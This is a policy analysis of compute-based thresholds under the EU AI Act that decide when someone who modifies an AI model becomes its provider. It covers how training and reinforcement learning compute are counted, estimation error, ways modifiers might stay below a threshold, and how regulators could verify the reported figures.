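A thousand examples can hardly teach a model mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from s1-32B that the ability to reason was already latent in the pre-trained weights. Guo and colleagues take a similar view of their own base model, whose pre-training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. Pistillo and Villalobos cite studies of models' internals, which found that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing mechanisms.

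Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many tries at each problem and counted it as solved if any try was correct. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one try, but the base models overtook them when both had many. On those problems, the training had made correct answers more likely without extending what the model could solve.

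Other results suggest that training can add new abilities. Muennighoff and colleagues ran the original Qwen model 64 times on each problem and took its most common answer, but it still scored well below s1-32B. This result isn't decisive, because the right answer can appear in a few of the 64 attempts without being the most common. Khatri and colleagues cite a stronger case, ProRL, in which researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported solution strategies that the base model lacked. Epoch AI also thinks that large-scale reinforcement learning has made models able to do tasks they could not do before, however long they ran.

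These findings are compatible if short training mostly draws out existing abilities and long training adds new ones. That would justify compute thresholds better than any calculation behind the existing fractions. The original developer would be responsible for abilities that others can easily draw out of its model, and responsibility would pass to a modifier once the training was long enough to add new ones.

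But a threshold of one third of base compute would then probably be too high. If ProRL's base model took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is typical for a model of that size trained on 18 trillion tokens, then ProRL's 16,000 hours on H100 chips, at 5% to 20% of peak speed, used about 2% to 7% of base compute. This is one study of a small model, and a regulator would need results from many more studies before setting a lower fraction.

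The argument for holding the original developer responsible for small modifications is strong, because the developer can try the known methods before release, sometimes for as little as $14. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows that a developer can also test much larger modifications. To allow for future methods, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means applying protective measures before a model reaches the capability level thought to be dangerous.

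However, a developer can't always foresee how others will draw out a latent ability. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, before DeepSeek published R1 and before Google released the model that generated the reasoning used to train s1-32B. Alibaba could not have included either in its tests, although both were later used to improve Qwen2.5 with little compute. A safety buffer helps only if it is large enough, and the gains that Davidson and colleagues measured in 2023 are a weak guide to the gains from methods nobody has invented yet.

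The developer of an open model can retest it when a new method appears, but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. From then on, only the modifier can test the changed model before releasing it, even if the change took less than a millionth of the compute used to train the base model.

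## Measuring the compute and staying below the threshold

A modifier whose run comes near a threshold has to work out how many FLOP count towards modification compute M and, under a relative threshold, base compute B. With either type of threshold, the count depends on the rules for what to include, and those rules can change it by more than any measurement error.

### What the European rules count

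The European Commission defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a systemic-risk model, or to find out whether a model is one, it is a cumulative total that generally covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training examples that a model wrote), unless the data are public. Discarded examples count too, so a company that generates 100 and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100.

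Even the cumulative total excludes some compute. A developer need not count compute used to train the teacher model in distillation or to train a reward model, which scores answers in reinforcement learning. The total also leaves out compute used for safety tests and for research that only added to the staff's knowledge.

Most of these exclusions are practical, but some depend on small distinctions. The compute used to generate ninety rejected samples counts towards the total, but the compute used in a failed experiment in generating synthetic data does not if the company discards the results. A company can also exclude the compute used to generate its synthetic data by publishing the data, because the Commission accepts that nobody may be able to tell it apart from other public data.

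Merging models can push the cumulative total above the systemic-risk threshold with almost no additional compute. The total includes the compute used to train each of the merged models, so combining two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP gives 1.2 × 10^25. If both models descend from the same base, adding their totals counts the base's compute twice. Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base once and adding only the compute unique to each model, but the Commission doesn't address this double counting.

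### One reinforcement learning run, four totals

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the compute for reinforcement learning into generating answers, updating the weights and running a reward model. By the usual count, generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six.

Suppose a company modifies a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its base compute is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The company has the model generate 10 trillion tokens of answers and scores every answer with a reward model of the same size. It then trains the model once on the most useful quarter, which is 2.5 trillion tokens.

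| What counts | Modification compute (FLOP) | Share of base |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates only | 1.2 × 10^23 | 17% |
| Also generating the answers it kept | 1.6 × 10^23 | 22% |
| Also generating the answers it discarded | 2.8 × 10^23 | 39% |
| Also running the reward model | 4.4 × 10^23 | 61% |

The base is an ordinary model, so the narrower definition applies and the company probably isn't a provider. It is unclear whether generating the answers "directly" contributes to the updates. Erben and colleagues use nearly the same phrase and count reinforcement learning loops in which the model's own outputs become its training data. But they also exclude outputs that never enter an update, which seems to rule out the discarded answers. On that reading, the figure is 22%, or a few percentage points more if the reward model's work on the kept answers is included.

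Now suppose the company does the same to a model with 120 billion parameters, also trained on 15 trillion tokens. Every share in the table stays the same, because the parameter count cancels. But this base took 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is presumed to be a systemic-risk model and the cumulative definition applies. The discarded answers now count, the share is at least 39%, and the company becomes a provider with the full safety duties. (The Commission excludes the training of a reward model but doesn't mention running one, so the figure could be 61%.)

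A fixed threshold is just as sensitive to how compute is defined, so lawmakers who choose one still have to decide what to count. For the larger model, the updates alone take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the 3.3 × 10^24 that the AI Office proposed as a threshold in April 2025. Including all generation brings the total to 4.2 × 10^24, above the threshold.

### Chip time and arithmetic

The compute used for generation is easy to overstate because generation takes so long. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generating answers of up to 16,000 tokens took 91% of the running time of reinforcement learning in mathematics and 84% in programming. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation at the same length can consume 70% of computational resources. But chips spend much of the generation time loading the model's weights from memory for each new token, or waiting for the longest answer in a batch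 to finish.

This matters because the Commission lets providers estimate compute from hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Suppose a company uses 1,000 H100-hours for a mathematics run, with 910 hours spent on generation and 90 on updates. If the chips reach half their peak speed during updates, the updates use 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP. If the company trains on each answer once, generation uses a third as much compute as the updates, bringing the total to about 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP. Assuming half of peak speed for all 1,000 hours, as the Commission does in its examples of ordinary training, would give 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, more than eight times that total.

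A careful modifier can avoid this by measuring the speed achieved or counting tokens. But a regulator can't publish one conversion rate for everyone, because the share of time spent on generation varies. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), it depends on model size, the task, the number and length of the answers, the time needed to score them and how the software schedules the work.

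### Estimating someone else's training run

The modifier at least has records of its own run. For the base model, it depends on what the developer published.

The token formula, 6 × N × D, is the easiest method for an open model, as long as the modifier counts only the active parameters. For Kimi K2.5, using the total parameters instead would overstate the compute 32-fold.

If the developer gives chip-hours instead of a token count, the hardware formula applies, but its result depends heavily on the assumed chip speed. One estimate in the Commission's annex is doubtful. It puts the training compute of a one-billion-parameter model, trained for 370,000 H100-hours, at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the token formula, that much compute would mean training on about 108 trillion tokens, three times the highest figure the annex gives for any other model. The chips may have run well below the assumed 50%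 of peak speed, or the hours may include other work, such as running a larger teacher model.

The range is much wider if a modifier knows only that a developer used 16,384 H100s for between two and four months. At 20% to 60% of peak speed, the run could have used from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. A third of that is between 5.6 × 10^24 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

For systemic-risk models, even a published token count isn't enough to calculate base compute, B. The cumulative definition also includes the compute used to generate the developer's private synthetic data, including discarded samples, and an outsider can't know how much that was. The token formula will therefore tend to underestimate B. The estimate is cautious because it also lowers the cutoff, but a modifier could take on duties that a full count would not have required.

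The Commission's fallback values are for modifiers who can neither know nor estimate the base model's compute, but the guidelines don't specify how rough an estimate can be and still count. The obvious standard is the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows for compute estimates in general. A single estimate with that margin covers true values that differ by a factor of at most 1.3 / 0.7, or about 1.9. If a modifier knows only that a base model was trained on 15 to 36 trillion tokens, the range spans a factor of 2.4, so under this standard the modifier would have to use the fallback.

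The result would be harsh. If the model has 8 billion parameters, a third of base compute is at least 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but the fallback is only about a seventh of that. It would make more sense to let modifiers use the low end of a range they can justify. They would still have a reason to look for better information, and the uncertainty would not count in their favour.

### Two errors instead of one

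Under the 30% rule, an estimate is acceptable if the provider honestly judges that the true value lies within 30% of it. Suppose a modifier reports that its run used exactly one third of base compute. The true M may be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 times the reported figure, and so may the true B. The true ratio could therefore be as low as

1/3 × 0.7 / 1.3 ≈ 0.18

or as high as

1/3 × 1.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.62

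With a fixed threshold A, a modifier who reports using exactly A has actually used between 0.7 × A and 1.3 × A. The highest possible value is 1.9 times the lowest, compared with 3.4 times for the ratio.

Because of this uncertainty, a modifier that wants to be sure its true ratio is below one third would have to stop at an estimated 18%. Under a fixed rule, it could go to 77% of the cutoff. A modifier whose true ratio is 40% could also choose assumptions that make M look small and B look large, and report 22% with both estimates inside the margin. That would be dishonest, because the margin covers best judgements and the Commission expects providers to document their assumptions, but the dishonesty would be hard to prove.

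The extremes require the two errors to point in opposite directions, and often they won't. If a modifier uses the token formula for both runs and miscounts the active parameters, the mistake cancels and the ratio is still right. Under a fixed threshold, the compute estimate would be off by the same factor as the parameter count. Someone who fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's online service may not know how many parameters it has, and so can't calculate M. But they know how many tokens they submitted, and if the developer published its own token count, that is enough to calculate a ratio. Williams and colleagues warn that modifiers may be unable to assess their compute accurately, and suggest the amount of fine-tuning data as an alternative measure.

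The cancellation fails when the two runs are of different kinds, such as ordinary pre-training followed by reinforcement learning, or full training followed by an adapter. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* assumes that updating a small adapter takes about 85% as much compute as updating the whole model, while Erben and colleagues' count of operations gives about two thirds. Both conventions are reasonable, and the choice between them alone changes M by more than a quarter.

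Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both a hardware-based and a token-based estimate of compute. Across 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference hardly matters for their intended threshold, which separates models that differ tenfold, but it matters a good deal for a cutoff at one third of another uncertain number. Even so, a modifier of a systemic-risk model must state its compute to two significant figures when it notifies the Commission.

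### How to stay below

The simplest way to avoid an absolute or relative threshold is to stop modifying the model just before reaching it. The modifier gives up little capability, since abilities don't jump at the cutoff. Lowering the threshold would only make modifiers stop earlier.

A company can also stay below an absolute or a relative threshold by dividing one large modification into several smaller ones, unless the rules add the runs together. The European guidelines don't clearly do so. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate", which is enough to stop a single company from splitting its own work. Hiring contractors shouldn't help the company either. Under the guidelines, a company that has a model developed on its behalf and then markets it is the provider, so the contractors' runs naturally count as its own.

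Thresholds are harder to apply when independent companies modify a model in turn. Suppose a base model took 10^24 FLOP and four companies each stay just under a one-third threshold. If the third is measured against the original model's compute, together they add about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If it is measured against the total compute behind the version each company downloaded, the allowance grows by a third at every step, and together they add nearly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The finished model has then had more than three times the original training compute, but none of the four companies counts as a new provider. Under a fixed threshold the allowance doesn't grow, although four companies can still use almost four times the cutoff between them.

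Adding up the compute used across the whole chain would close this gap under both designs, but it could make the last company responsible for everyone's work. If three companies have used nearly all of the allowance, a fourth could become a provider after a few hours of fine-tuning. Lawmakers could require the final run to meet a minimum size, but this would leave a smaller version of the same gap. The last company would also need to know how much compute the others had used.

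**Choosing a convenient base model.** Modifiers can stay below a relative threshold more easily by starting from a model that was trained with more compute. A run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP is 42% of base compute for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, but only 17% for a model of the same size trained on 36 trillion. The second model costs no more to modify or run, and it may well be better. Adding up successive modifications does not prevent this. The main limit is that a much larger base model may be a systemic-risk model, for which more kinds of compute count and the duties are heavier.

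A fixed threshold instead gives modifiers a reason to choose a model with fewer active parameters. A modifier who switches from 70 billion to 32 billion active parameters can train on more than twice as many tokens with the same number of FLOP.

Distillation gets around both absolute and relative thresholds, because the compute used to train the teacher model doesn't count. The compute used to run the teacher counts only in some cases. Suppose a company modifies the earlier base model with 120 billion parameters. It has a teacher with 400 billion parameters write 5 trillion tokens and keeps a tenth of them. Training on those tokens takes 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of base compute. Generating the full set takes another 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the share to 40% and makes the company a provider. If the company publishes the data, the generation compute no longer counts and the share falls back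 to 3%. For an ordinary base model, the narrower definition would probably exclude the generation compute even if the data stayed private. If the teacher is a closed model that the company pays to use, the company may not know the teacher's size, which it needs to calculate the generation compute.

A modifier can also train less and let the finished model compute for longer on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer usually saves about 99% of training compute. Their estimate is for training in general, but if it also held for modifications, one that would have used 50% of the base model's training compute could use 0.5% instead. Every use of the model would then need more compute, so the method suits a few difficult tasks better than a popular chatbot. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take the extra compute into account.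 Erben and colleagues would leave it out because deployers usually decide how long a model runs.

| Move | Avoids a fixed threshold | Avoids a relative threshold | Does adding up modifications help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping just short | Yes | Yes | No |
| Splitting one company's work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passing the model between companies | Yes | Yes | Only if the total covers the whole chain |
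| Choosing a base trained on more tokens | No | Yes | No |
| Choosing a base with fewer active parameters | Yes | No | No |
| Using distillation or longer answers | Yes | Yes | No |

Neither threshold design is much harder to avoid than the other in this respect. Choosing a base model that was trained for longer is probably the most useful of these ways to stay below the threshold in practice, because modifiers may do it for ordinary commercial reasons without thinking about the law.

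### Checking the figures

Regulators have few ways to catch a false compute count, and most of those that Erben and colleagues describe were designed for large original training runs. A regulator could compare a developer's hardware-based and token-based estimates, or make a third estimate from the electricity used. Because these methods often disagree, Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. A modifier who reported 10% instead of 40% would pass this test, since the gap is only fourfold.

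Cloud companies could report how much computation each customer ran. A customer using tens of thousands of connected chips is one simple sign of a large training run. A modification at SB 1047's cutoff of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would fit that description, since it would occupy 16,384 H100s for about six weeks. A modification using a third of 10^23 FLOP would take 64 chips about twelve days and look like any other job. A high fixed threshold is therefore much easier to enforce than a relative threshold on small models. Even for large runs, a customer could divide the work between cloud companies. About three quarters of data centres are also outside Europe, where the Commission would need other governments' help.

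Erben and colleagues also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This is a poor test for modifications, because it would flag the model that gained 23 points on a mathematics competition from 26 minutes of training, even though its developers described exactly what they did. Protecting whistleblowers, which the AI Act already does, seems more promising, at least in companies with more than a handful of employees.

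To check a ratio, the Commission would also need the base developer's figure. Providers normally have to record their training compute in technical documentation that the Commission can request. But providers of ordinary open-source models are exempt from that duty, and their models are among the easiest for outsiders to modify. The Commission can still ask these providers for information, though they may not have a prepared record.

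So far, the AI Office seems to have published guidance on modifications, not audits. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes answers to questions from webinars and consultations, including how duties may shift when someone fine-tunes another company's model.

Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers could be required to record which model they started from and how they changed it. They compare this to European food law, which requires each business to know who supplied a product and who received it next, so that regulators can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions. If modifiers' records also included a running total of compute and tokens, and developers published the same two numbers with their original models, each modifier would need to check only the model it started from. That would settle most questions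 about base compute and make it possible to add up a chain of modifications under either a fixed or a relative threshold.
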